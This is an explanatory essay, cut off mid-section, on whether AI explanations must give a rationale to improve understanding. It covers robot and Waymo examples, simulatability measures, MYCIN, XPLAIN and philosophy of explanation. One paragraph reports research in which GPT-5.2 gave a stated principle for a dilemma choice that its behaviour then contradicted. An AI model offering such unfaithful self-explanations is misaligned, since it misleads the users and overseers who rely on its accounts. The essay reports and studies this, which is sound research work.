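# Must an explanation give a system's rationale to improve human understanding?

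## Rationales, mechanisms and how understanding is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the behaviour of automated systems understandable to people. Its methods produce many kinds of explanation, including printouts of the rules a program applied, rankings of the inputs that mattered most, and a language model's written reasons for its own answer. Some researchers hold that people come to understand a behaviour by learning its rationale, an account of why the behaviour makes sense given a goal and some facts about the world. They argue that most of these explanations leave the rationale out. The claim grew out of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs built from specialists' rules, whose users wanted more than a replay of those rules, as Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues recount in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). The strong form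 of the claim is that explanations without a rationale fail to improve understanding. Critics reply that an account of causes is enough, or that the best explanation depends on what a person wants to find out.

The dispute matters in practice to anyone who has to predict what a machine will do. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, so a driver waiting behind one could reasonably expect it to move off. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage caused a surge of requests, which created a backlog and delayed some responses. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some cars froze and caused traffic jams, according to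 Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Knowing about the queue of requests would have helped the driver behind anticipate the delay, but knowing the purpose of the four-way-stop rule would not have. The company's cars still surprise people at intersections. In November 2026, Waymo recalled them over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

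Sometimes a robot stops without any rationale. In January 2026 a delivery robot stood on railway tracks in Miami for about 15 minutes, until a train destroyed it. Its maker blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440*. If so, a bystander who assumed the robot had a reason to stop would have been wrong to wait for it to move.

### One stop, four explanations

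An invented example makes the kinds of explanation easier to compare. A delivery robot travelling along a pavement reaches a cycle crossing and stops for four seconds, although the crossing is empty. On the left are a tall hedge and, next to the crossing, a small reflector that an engineer has fixed to a post. Someone who asks why the robot stopped could get any of four answers.

A reasoning trace is a record of the steps or rules a system executed, such as "Rule 14 fired: at a marked crossing, halt for four seconds." Traces from current software agents are much longer. The method in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns a raw log of an agent's actions, calls to outside tools, tool outputs, timestamps and intermediate states into a structured report that non-technical users can inspect.

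Causal explanations name the factors that would have changed a system's behaviour had they been different. Mechanistic explanations are causal explanations that also describe the system's parts and how they interact, such as "The left sensor picked up the reflector, its reading passed a threshold, and the controller cut the motor."

The statement "The left sensor weighed most" is a feature attribution, which ranks parts of the input by their influence on the output. It is also a causal explanation, but a thin one, because it leaves out what the sensor detected.

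"The hedge hides cyclists coming from the left, and stopping gives them time to come into view" is the only answer that gives a rationale. Just "for safety" would be a functional explanation, one that cites a purpose (psychologists also call these teleological). The rationale adds the fact about the hedge that makes stopping serve that purpose.

Now suppose a gardener removes the hedge. Someone given only the rationale will conclude that the robot no longer needs to stop, and may well expect it to keep going. Someone given the mechanism will correctly expect it to stop as before, because the reflector is still on its post. The trace leads to the same correct prediction if the reader knows what "marked" means. The attribution does not settle whether the robot will stop, because a reader could easily suppose that the left sensor had been responding to the hedge.

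In the reverse case, the hedge remains but mud covers the reflector. A reader who knows the mechanism can predict that the robot will now drive straight across, but would not see, without the rationale, that this is dangerous.

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) separates teleological and mechanistic explanations from counterfactual ones, which describe how events could have turned out differently. A counterfactual can give either a cause or a reason. "If the pedestrians were not crossing, the car would not have stopped" identifies a cause, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" gives the reason for stopping. The paper also sets aside descriptions that only rephrase the event, such as "the car stopped because it ground to a halt", though people often offer them as explanations.

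### Three things called a rationale

The rationale misled its reader about the hedge because an engineer, not the robot, had done the reasoning when deciding where to put reflectors. Suppose instead that the robot has a camera, estimates how far it can see along the cycle path, and stops whenever a cyclist could arrive from out of sight. The same sentence about hidden cyclists now describes a goal that the robot acts on. If the hedge is removed, this robot doesn't stop, as a person given the rationale would predict.

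For systems of this sort, purposes can be the better guide. Gyevnar and colleagues note that purposes identify causes that are robust to changes in the background. Someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed, so an observer who knows the intention can predict the arrival without knowing the roads.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system moved by reasons, unlike one that is not, would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The paper therefore attributes the goal of a comfortable room to the thermostat together with the process that created it. By the same reasoning, it denies that most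 policies trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) are agents once training has ended and the policies are frozen.

This standard is stricter than the hedge test. The camera robot adapts to a missing hedge because its engineers foresaw blocked views, but it might fail to adapt if stopping became the hazard. The word "knew" also matters, because a robot that plans from last year's map will keep stopping for a hedge that is no longer there. To predict the robot's behavior from its goal, an observer needs to know what information the robot has.

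Researchers who study language models use "rationale" in another sense, to mean a piece of text. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, define rationales as free-form textual justifications of a prediction, usually written by a language model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, distinguish post-hoc explanations, which the model writes after its answer, from chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Neither kind has to mention a goal. For example, "The second sentence of the passage gives the date" counts as a rationale in this sense, though it only points to part of the input.

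The text also does not have to match what the model acts on. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle, so the stated principle failed the hedge test.

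"Rationale" therefore covers a goal the system acts on, a designer's reasons (a design rationale), and a model's own account in words (a self-explanation). Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. If students operate a device better once they know what its designer intended, that is evidence about design rationales supplied by people who knew them. It doesn't show whether a chatbot's paragraph about itself would also help. If a chain of thought helps readers predict a model's answers, the help may come from the steps it lists, with no goal involved.

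### Testing whether a person understands

Experimenters cannot observe understanding directly, so they use a task as a proxy for it. Here are the main tasks, applied to the robot with the reflector.

| Measure | A question an experimenter could ask |
|---|---|
| Self-rating | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand why the robot stopped? |
| Recall | Which sensor cut the motor, and what had it picked up? |
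| Forward prediction | Here is another crossing, with a reflector. Will the robot stop? |
| Counterfactual prediction | At the first crossing, would it have stopped without the hedge? |
| Transfer | The robot will soon serve a new street. Where should the reflectors go? |

Self-ratings are easy to collect but are weak evidence of understanding. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance. Hase and Bansal (2020) collected ratings alongside a prediction test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* and did not find that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped.

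Recall is harder to fake. Mueller and colleagues include knowledge tests among the ways to assess a user's mental model, the working knowledge that lets a person interpret and predict a system. Other ways include asking the user to draw a diagram or explain how the system works. But a participant can repeat the sentence about the sensor threshold word for word without noticing that it makes the hedge irrelevant.

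Prediction tests address this weakness. They measure simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict a system's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposed a forward version, in which people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Hase and Bansal pointed out that this task can be trivial because many explanations reveal the answer. For example, LIME, a popular attribution method, displays a predicted probability next to its ranking of features.

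Hase and Bansal's own design closes that gap. Participants first study 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predict its output on new inputs. They return to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predict again. The explained examples never appear in the test. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, because otherwise a participant could score well just by knowing the true answers. However, everyone looks at the examples twice, so some of any improvement may come from the second look.

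Counterfactual prediction starts from a case the person has already seen. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted participants to say what would have to change for the output to change. Hase and Bansal instead altered the input themselves and asked for the new output, which is easier to score. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adds that a reader may be unable to infer any output for the altered input, and calls such an input unsimulatable. For example, a reader told that "the left sensor weighed most" cannot infer what the system would do if the hedge were missing. The paper therefore scores explanations on generality as well as on precision, which is the agreement between what readers infer and what the model does.

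The size of the alteration matters too. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that rates a hummingbird as heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader needs to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. The explanation is not at fault for leaving this out, because the new question depends on general knowledge.

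Transfer tasks ask people to use what they learned in a new situation, often by doing something. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard real tasks with real users, such as doctors making diagnoses, as the most direct but an expensive way to test an explanation. For the robot, the transfer question in the table favours people who know the rationale, since reflectors belong wherever something blocks the view. The hedge question favours people who know the mechanism, so an experimenter who uses only one of these questions partly determines which explanation appears to work better.

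Many recent studies replace the human participant with a second language model, which is far cheaper. Poché and colleagues tested this approach on items drawn evenly from a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, so a judge model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, a judge that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7, so it matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation. A high score from such a judge may therefore be very weak evidence about the explanation, and it is at best indirect evidence about people.

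### Simulatability gain

The remedy for a misleading raw score is to subtract what the predictor could do anyway. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase test of this kind, first without explanations and then with them. The difference is the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In Mayne and colleagues' version, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question both with and without the explanation. The gain therefore measures how much the explanation helps beyond seeing one of the model's answers.

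Suppose participants predict the robot correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% of the time with one. The gain is 10 percentage points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much room there was. A group that starts at 95% cannot gain 10 points however good the explanation, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the errors left to fix:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

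Here the normalised gain is 0.10 divided by 0.30, or one third, which means the explanation removed a third of the errors. A rise from 50% to 60% is also a gain of 10 points, but a normalised gain of only one fifth. A value of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it misled people. Negative values can go below −1. For example, a fall from 90% to 70% gives −2.

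The ratio was familiar in physics teaching long before anyone applied it to language models. Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, used it to compare 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students, dividing each course's average improvement by the largest improvement possible. The ratio can be calculated from the class averages, or calculated for each student and then averaged. PhysPort's *Normalized gain* notes that the two results may differ quite a bit in small classes, a problem that also matters for small experiments. If one participant goes from 90% to 95% and another from 50% to 60%, averaging their individual normalised gains gives 0.35, while using their average scores gives 0.25.

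Normalising also magnifies noise when the starting score is high, as Mayne and colleagues caution. If the starting score is 98 out of 100, one more correct answer gives a normalised gain of one half, and one fewer gives minus one half. Reports of a large normalised gain should therefore include the starting accuracy and the number of questions.

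## The case that people need the rationale

The case for the rationale grew out of work on MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on diagnosing infections and choosing drugs for them. MYCIN used if-then rules that medical experts had helped to write, and a physician could interrupt a consultation for an explanation of why it needed a piece of information. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, later built GUIDON, a tutoring program meant to teach medical students from the same rules. The explanations turned out to be of surprisingly little use to students, which Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, attributes to information missing from the rules.

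### MYCIN's answers to WHY

MYCIN reasoned backwards from goals. To find out which organisms were causing a patient's meningitis, it collected its rules for identifying organisms and tried to establish whether each rule's conditions held. Rule 543, for example, applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It gives *E. coli* a weight of 0.4 as a possible cause and gives two other bacteria lower weights. Whenever a condition was unknown, establishing it became a new goal.

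The WHY command retraced these goals. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN asks whether J. Smith is a "compromised host" (a patient with weakened defences against infection). The user types WHY, and MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed. The user types WHY again, and MYCIN replies that immunosuppression bears on whether Smith has received steroids. A third WHY leads to Rule 543 and the organisms causing the infection. Each time, the program looks up the rule that contains its current goal and prints the goal that rule would help settle.

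The WHY command therefore gave a purpose of a kind, by showing what a question was for. But a student who has reached Rule 543 still does not know why steroids should point to *E. coli*, and typing WHY again will only produce a higher goal. Clancey calls the link between a rule's conditions and its conclusion the rule's justification, and MYCIN contained none. Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had already pointed out that it could not answer "why" in this sense.

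MYCIN also had no explicit account of its strategy. In Rule 543, the condition "meningitis" comes before the condition "bacterial", so MYCIN works from the general diagnosis to the specific one. The rule writers had built that plan into the order of the conditions, and the program could not report it. (The order in which MYCIN tried competing rules had no plan behind it.) Another rule checks that the patient is over 17 just before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there to stop MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking. But the two conditions look alike in print, so a student could easily take adulthood as evidence for the bacteria that the rule names.

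Some rules need no further explanation. For "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant," Clancey thinks it enough to point out that the rule rests on common knowledge. Other rules rest on definitions or on the identifying properties of a class of organisms. He found that the difficulty lay mainly with rules that depend on an underlying disease process. He concluded this from building GUIDON and studying the rules closely, not from comparing students who had the justifications with those who did not.

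### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's main example is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he wrote an essay in April 1975 asking why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

The missing justification is a short chain:

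tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bone → the teeth discolour permanently → people mind having discoloured teeth → do not give the drug

The experts had good reason to leave out the middle of the chain, because its steps are the same for nearly every patient and a program gains nothing by working through them each time. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. MYCIN also performed well without justifications. The chain becomes useful when the rule does not settle a case.

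Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that will probably be fatal, and tetracycline is the only effective drug available. Someone who has learned only the rule can't tell whether the harm it prevents is worse than the infection, since for all they know tetracycline stops a young child's heart. Someone who has also learned the chain of reasons behind it can weigh stained teeth against death, and will give the drug. Clancey (1982) uses nearly the same case in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* to argue that people can break a rule deliberately when they understand its underlying assumptions, which he says experts do in difficult, non-standard situations.

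The rule does not mention pregnancy. A pregnant woman of thirty is over eight, so the rule gives no reason to withhold the drug from her. A learner who has the chain will look for growing bone and think of the fetus. The learner still needs to know whether tetracycline crosses the placenta, but knows from the chain to look this up. The drug does cross, and its standard labelling warns against use in the second half of pregnancy.

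The chain also helps a student interpret the age limit in the rule. Clancey's 1993 notes give the limit as seven instead of eight. A student who knows only the rule cannot tell whether the difference matters, but one who knows about the teeth can see that the limit roughly marks the end of a period of growth, and that patients a few months younger or older than the limit are much alike.

The two cases depend on different parts of the chain. For the child with the deadly infection, the learner needs to know how bad the outcome is, which comes at the end of the chain. For the pregnant woman, the learner needs to know what the drug does inside the body.

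### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey proposed that a teaching program should record three kinds of knowledge alongside each rule. Rule 543, about steroids, shows what each kind adds.

Support knowledge is the justification. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

Structural knowledge places the terms of a rule in more general categories. Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and *E. coli* belongs to the gram-negative rods, a group of bacteria that are an unusual cause of meningitis. These categories help a student recognise the same idea in other rules. Another of MYCIN's rules links a low white blood cell count to the same three bacteria as Rule 543. As written, the two rules have little else in common. A student who knows that a low count is another way of being a compromised host needs to learn only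 one principle for both.

Strategic knowledge is a plan for what to pursue first. Clancey wanted programs to represent such plans in general terms, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", a rule to be applied after pursuing the common causes. A student can apply that advice to other diseases because it is not specific to meningitis. Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rules along these lines in a system called NEOMYCIN. It would ask whether a patient was a compromised host before asking about particular blood counts, as an efficient physician would.

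Here, support knowledge gives the rationale for a rule, and strategic knowledge gives it for a line of questioning. Structural knowledge lets a learner apply either kind of knowledge to a new case.

In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) later used similar distinctions to sort the explanations that expert systems gave, using a broken-down car as an example. In a reasoning trace, the system reports that the engine spluttered and that spluttering can mean a faulty fuel filter. In a strategic explanation, it reports that it checked the fuel supply first because the symptoms suggested a problem there. In what Southwick calls a deep explanation, it reports that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

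### How XPLAIN kept its reasons

William Swartout found the same gap in another medical program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is not far below a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. The drug also increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from the natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood increases automaticity too, so the Advisor reduced the dose when it found either.

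The original Advisor produced explanations by translating its code into English. For calcium, it reported that if the level was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. If a user asked why it requested the calcium level, it printed its current goals, which were to begin therapy, check sensitivities and check the sensitivity due to calcium. None of these explanations mentioned automaticity. Some lines described only record-keeping, which was more likely to confuse a physician than to help.

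Swartout (1981) argues in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a better translator would not have solved the problem. The programmer had used the facts about calcium and the heart to decide what code to write, but the finished code could run without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Programmers could attach ready-made sentences to the code, but they would have to anticipate every question, and someone might later change the code without changing the sentences.

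Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the Advisor's code and recorded how it did so.

1. XPLAIN starts with a domain model, a set of facts about causes and effects. Among them are the facts that high calcium, low potassium and extra digitalis each increase automaticity, and that increased automaticity can cause fibrillation.
2. It also has domain principles, which are general methods for reaching a goal. One of them is for anticipating a drug's toxicity. It includes a pattern to look for: any finding in the patient that can cause a dangerous change which too much of the drug can also cause. The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has such a finding and otherwise to maintain it.
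3. The part of XPLAIN that writes code begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into more specific goals, including "anticipate toxicity".
4. To achieve that goal, it selects the toxicity principle and compares the pattern with the domain model. It finds two matches, high calcium and low potassium, and creates a separate step for each.
5. It continues to break goals down until only basic operations are left, such as multiplying numbers or setting variables. These operations make up the finished Advisor.
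6. It saves the whole tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure, together with the facts that it matched along the way.

When a user asks why the new Advisor prompts for the potassium level, XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and states the goal above it, then the matched facts, then the method. Here the goal is to anticipate digitalis toxicity, the facts are that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, and the method is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the parallel with potassium.

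This is literally a design rationale, because it records XPLAIN's reasons for writing each piece of code. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, adds that justifications can alert users when a program is being pushed beyond its expertise. In the Advisor's case, a recent heart attack also increases automaticity, but XPLAIN's model did not include heart attacks. A physician who reads the justification for the potassium question could work out that a heart attack also calls for caution, and notice that the program has not asked about one. The old printout of reduction factors does not include the reasoning needed to notice this omission.

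Swartout's evidence that users wanted justifications came from informal trials in spring 1979. Medical students and fellows ran the original Advisor and asked questions aloud, which Swartout tried to answer. He recorded and transcribed the sessions but did no formal analysis. One participant asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The Advisor's own explanations could not have supplied this reason.

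The trials show that some users ask for the rationale unprompted, but they include no count of how often this happened and no test of whether the answers improved anyone's understanding. Some participants also asked for other things. One wanted to know how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, which a good trace could show. Another was unsure whether to call a patient's kidney function "stable" when it was abnormal but unchanging, and needed only a definition.

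### Explaining actions by reasons

Philosophers of history were arguing over a similar gap before either program existed. One side held the covering-law model, in which explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given general laws and the particular circumstances. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, illustrates the model with an observation the philosopher John Dewey made while washing dishes. When Dewey took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate, soap bubbles swelled out from under the rims and then shrank back. The air trapped inside had expanded as the hot glass warmed it, then contracted as both cooled. The temperatures and the gas laws explain the bubbles without reference to any purpose.

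William Dray thought that explanations of human action often show why the action seemed right to the person who took it. His main example in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) is Louis XIV's decision to withdraw military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688. This was a mistake, because it helped William of Orange invade England successfully. The historian G. M. Trevelyan explains that Louis expected an invasion to start a long civil war in England, which would leave him free to conquer Europe. Louis was wrong, but a reader who knows what he expected can see why withdrawing seemed right to him.

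Dray calls this a rational explanation. It reconstructs a calculation that leads from the agent's beliefs, purposes and principles to the action, whether or not the agent consciously went through it. To succeed, it must make the action appear appropriate from the agent's point of view, so that the historian can work through the calculation too. A law about what kings usually do in such circumstances would leave out this calculation.

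Dray did not think that every action has a rationale. He cites a historian who could find no logic in the English politics of 1659 and 1660 and thought the period needed a psychologist. "We give reasons if we can, and turn to empirical laws if we must," he wrote. He also thought that exceptions affect reasons and laws differently. A law about what people always do has to be changed if they sometimes don't do it. But a principle of action prescribes what to do, so it can still hold even if people often do something else.

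Hempel saw a problem in that looseness. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out Dray's form of explanation and Hempel's own, which differ in their middle steps.

| | Dray's form | Hempel's form |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Agent A was in a situation of kind C. | Agent A was in a situation of kind C. |
| Link | In such a situation, the thing to do is x. | A was a rational agent, and any rational agent in such a situation will probably do x. |
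| Conclusion | Therefore, A did x. | Therefore, A did x. |

Hempel objected that Dray's link is a norm, a point he restated in *Dispositional Explanation and the Covering-Law Model*. People often fail to do what they should, so the fact that x was the thing to do cannot explain why A did it. The explanation must also state that A was disposed to act on the norm.

One reply is that Hempel asks for too much regularity. *Explaining the Explainers* gives the example of Thomas Becket, who changed his way of life when he became archbishop. People can revise or reject the policies they live by, and they sometimes do improbable things, so it is hard to see how a law about what any rational agent would do could explain the change. Yet we can see why the change was reasonable for a new archbishop, even if another rational man would have carried on as before.

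The reply works fairly well for people, whom we normally presume to act for reasons until the evidence suggests otherwise. Dray relies openly on this presumption. The presumption is much less safe for machines such as the delivery robot, which stopped for a reflector, not for hidden cyclists. So for a machine, someone has to establish the extra fact Hempel wanted, for instance with the hedge test.

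Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour that takes Hempel's extra fact as a working assumption. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett's example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess-playing computer. An opponent who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can often predict its next move without knowing its program. Predicting the same move from the state of its circuits would take far too long.

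This supports the value of rationales, but it does not show that people need them. The chess player does well knowing the goals but not the mechanism, so the example leaves open how well someone would do knowing only the mechanism. Dennett considers that question in *True Believers* (1981), which imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour entirely from physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But unless they see the broker as someone placing an order, they will miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

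The Martians make no wrong predictions, so prediction tests would not detect the kind of understanding they lack. Human beings, however, cannot calculate everything from physics and have to rely on simpler patterns, so knowing the goal may be their only practical way to predict. The stance can still fail. If the chess program has a fault that makes it ignore threats from knights, an opponent who assumes that it is rational will be surprised. In such cases, Dennett advises falling back on how the system is designed or physically built.

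### The argument in premises

The arguments from medicine and philosophy can be combined as follows.

1. People understand a behaviour to the extent that they can deal correctly with cases that nobody has explained to them.
2. A rule of behaviour serves its goal only while certain facts about the world hold and no more important goal gets in the way.
3. Some new cases fall outside those limits, and in others the same facts matter although the rule does not mention them.
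4. To recognise such cases, a person has to know the goal and the relevant facts, which together make up the rationale.
5. Records of a system's steps and descriptions of its parts usually leave the rationale out, because the system can run without it.
6. People cannot reliably work out a missing rationale for themselves.
7. Therefore, explanations without a rationale fail to improve understanding.

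The conclusion is too strong, because the premises establish at most that people without the rationale will mishandle some new cases. A student who has seen only the tetracycline rule can still predict that MYCIN will withhold the drug from a five-year-old it has never assessed, which is an improvement on knowing nothing. Someone could defend the conclusion by counting only the harder cases as tests of understanding, but that would make it true by definition. A more defensible conclusion is that explanations without a rationale leave a gap that more detail about the program cannot fill.

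Premise 6, that people cannot supply the rationale themselves, is truer of some people than others. An experienced paediatrician who reads the tetracycline rule will probably think of teeth at once. Even Clancey's own explanations rely on readers to fill in some steps. One explanation links alcoholism to a type of meningitis by pointing out that organisms from an alcoholic's mouth and throat can get into the lungs. The reader must already know that the bacterium responsible normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it can travel in the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining. The argument is therefore strongest for novices, such as the students GUIDON was meant to teach.

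### Causes inside the rationale

A more serious difficulty with using MYCIN as evidence is that the justification for the tetracycline rule is a causal explanation, apart from the premise that people care about their teeth. Clancey classes the rule as a causal rule, and he describes the justification of the steroids rule as a causal argument. XPLAIN's domain model is a network of causes and effects, and Southwick classes XPLAIN's explanations as "deep", meaning that they justify a system's results by linking them to a causal model.

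Clancey's other examples follow the same pattern. He describes a demonstration program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a standard sequence of events, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, reproduces and causes symptoms. He also recalls an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the disease did not normally occur. Patients usually caught it by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but this time unusual winds had carried the organisms to them. MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed these cases, but a human expert could make sense of them by knowing the mechanism by which the disease spreads.

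Someone who believes causal explanations are enough can therefore accept nearly everything Clancey reports. On that reading, MYCIN's explanations failed because they left out causes, and those causes concerned bones and bacteria rather than the program. The goal of avoiding black teeth hardly needed teaching, since, as Clancey remarks, we don't feel compelled to ask why people don't want them.

Defenders of the rationale can answer that a goal determines which causes are worth mentioning. A full causal account of tetracycline in a child's body would include how the gut absorbs it, how it acts on bacteria and how it binds chemically to bone. If the goal is to avoid lasting harm, the relevant part is the one that ends in discoloured teeth. XPLAIN makes this selection explicit because its pattern retrieves only findings that share a dangerous effect with the drug. But this shows only that whoever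 writes an explanation should have the goal in mind. The learner may not need to hear it, particularly when it is obvious, such as keeping a patient alive.

The medical examples also concern how well people understand medicine, which is different from understanding a machine well enough to predict it. In the case of the six-year-old with the deadly infection, knowing the rationale lets a student correctly decide to give tetracycline. But if the student also assumes that MYCIN acts on that rationale, they will wrongly expect it to recommend the drug, which the rule as written forbids.

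Clancey's later view leaves more room for this difference. In his 1993 notes he still thinks the division into strategy, structure and support holds up, but he now calls justifications design rationales rather than objective proofs that a rule is correct. People can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, and a good design rationale should explain what went wrong when people used the previous version. He also criticises the assumption that experts have knowledge stored in their heads, which engineers transfer to a program and the program transfers to students. Students need to know what a program's categories gloss over, where experts disagree, and when a standard picture of a disease is misleading.

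In hindsight, he would instead have given medical students the original MYCIN, with some cases that showed off its abilities, and challenged them to defeat it by bringing cases from the clinic and explaining why it failed. To do that with the tetracycline rule, a student would have to know about the teeth and know that MYCIN had no information about them.

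## The case that a causal or mechanistic account is enough

People who think causal explanations are enough take prediction tasks as their model of understanding. For example, a student who wants to defeat MYCIN with a well-chosen case has to predict what the program will do with it. Their main theory comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) that an explanation succeeds if and only if it answers a range of questions about what would have happened had things been different.

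### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward's main example is the electric field around a long, straight wire with an even positive charge. The textbook derivation adds up the contributions of many small segments of the wire and arrives at

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge on each unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge would double the field, and moving twice as far away would halve it. Physicists can adapt the derivation to a wire bent into a circle. They can also see what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. On Hempel's covering-law model, the derivation explains the field because it shows that the field was to be expected. Woodward thinks it explains the field because it shows how the field would change.

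Some facts help people predict an outcome without explaining it. A falling barometer lets people expect a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Woodward distinguishes explanation from mere prediction by asking what an intervention would do. Roughly, an intervention changes one factor in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor and is independent of the outcome's other causes. Moving the barometer's needle by hand is an intervention, and it neither causes nor prevents a storm.

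An explanation also needs a generalisation that holds up under at least some interventions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" fails, since putting another kind of coin in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. The generalisation does not have to be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

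A rule relating a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives would presumably fail in a flood. The rule still explains the plant's height if it correctly gives the extra growth from certain increases in water and fertiliser. As Woodward (2000) puts it, explanatory relationships are ones that people could in principle use for manipulation and control.

Anyone who meets a new case asks a question of this kind. When a gardener removes the hedge at the robot's crossing, the neighbours want to know what the robot will do without it. The hedge is like the barometer, because hedges and stops go together along the route only because an engineer put reflectors beside hedges. Removing the hedge now won't change what the robot does, but removing it before the engineer's visit would have prevented the stop, because the engineer would have had no reason to fit a reflector. So a causal account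 can include the engineer's reasons as part of the reflector's history, without giving them a special status.

### The order of MYCIN's questions

Some behaviour has no rationale. When MYCIN looked for the organism causing a patient's meningitis, it tried the relevant rules in numerical order. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns steroids, so MYCIN considered alcoholism first. The numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. Clancey writes that there is "no implicit author rationale" for this order, and that rule order is the answer to why MYCIN considers one hypothesis before another.

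A student who insisted on a reason for the order might decide that alcoholism was the more likely cause, or the more urgent one to rule out. Knowing about the numbering lets a student correctly predict that MYCIN would have tried the steroids rule first if someone had entered it first.

Clancey raises the example as a problem for teaching, because the order of a physician's questions is not necessarily arbitrary and students should not copy MYCIN's. That is a good objection to using MYCIN as a model physician. It doesn't support the claim that explanations without a rationale fail to improve understanding, because in this example such an explanation does improve it. But the example covers only behaviour that has no rationale, so it leaves open whether a student can understand the tetracycline rule without being given its rationale.

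### One purpose, two ways of working

Systems with the same purpose can also work differently inside. For example, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to add numbers modulo 59, where counting restarts at 0 after 58.
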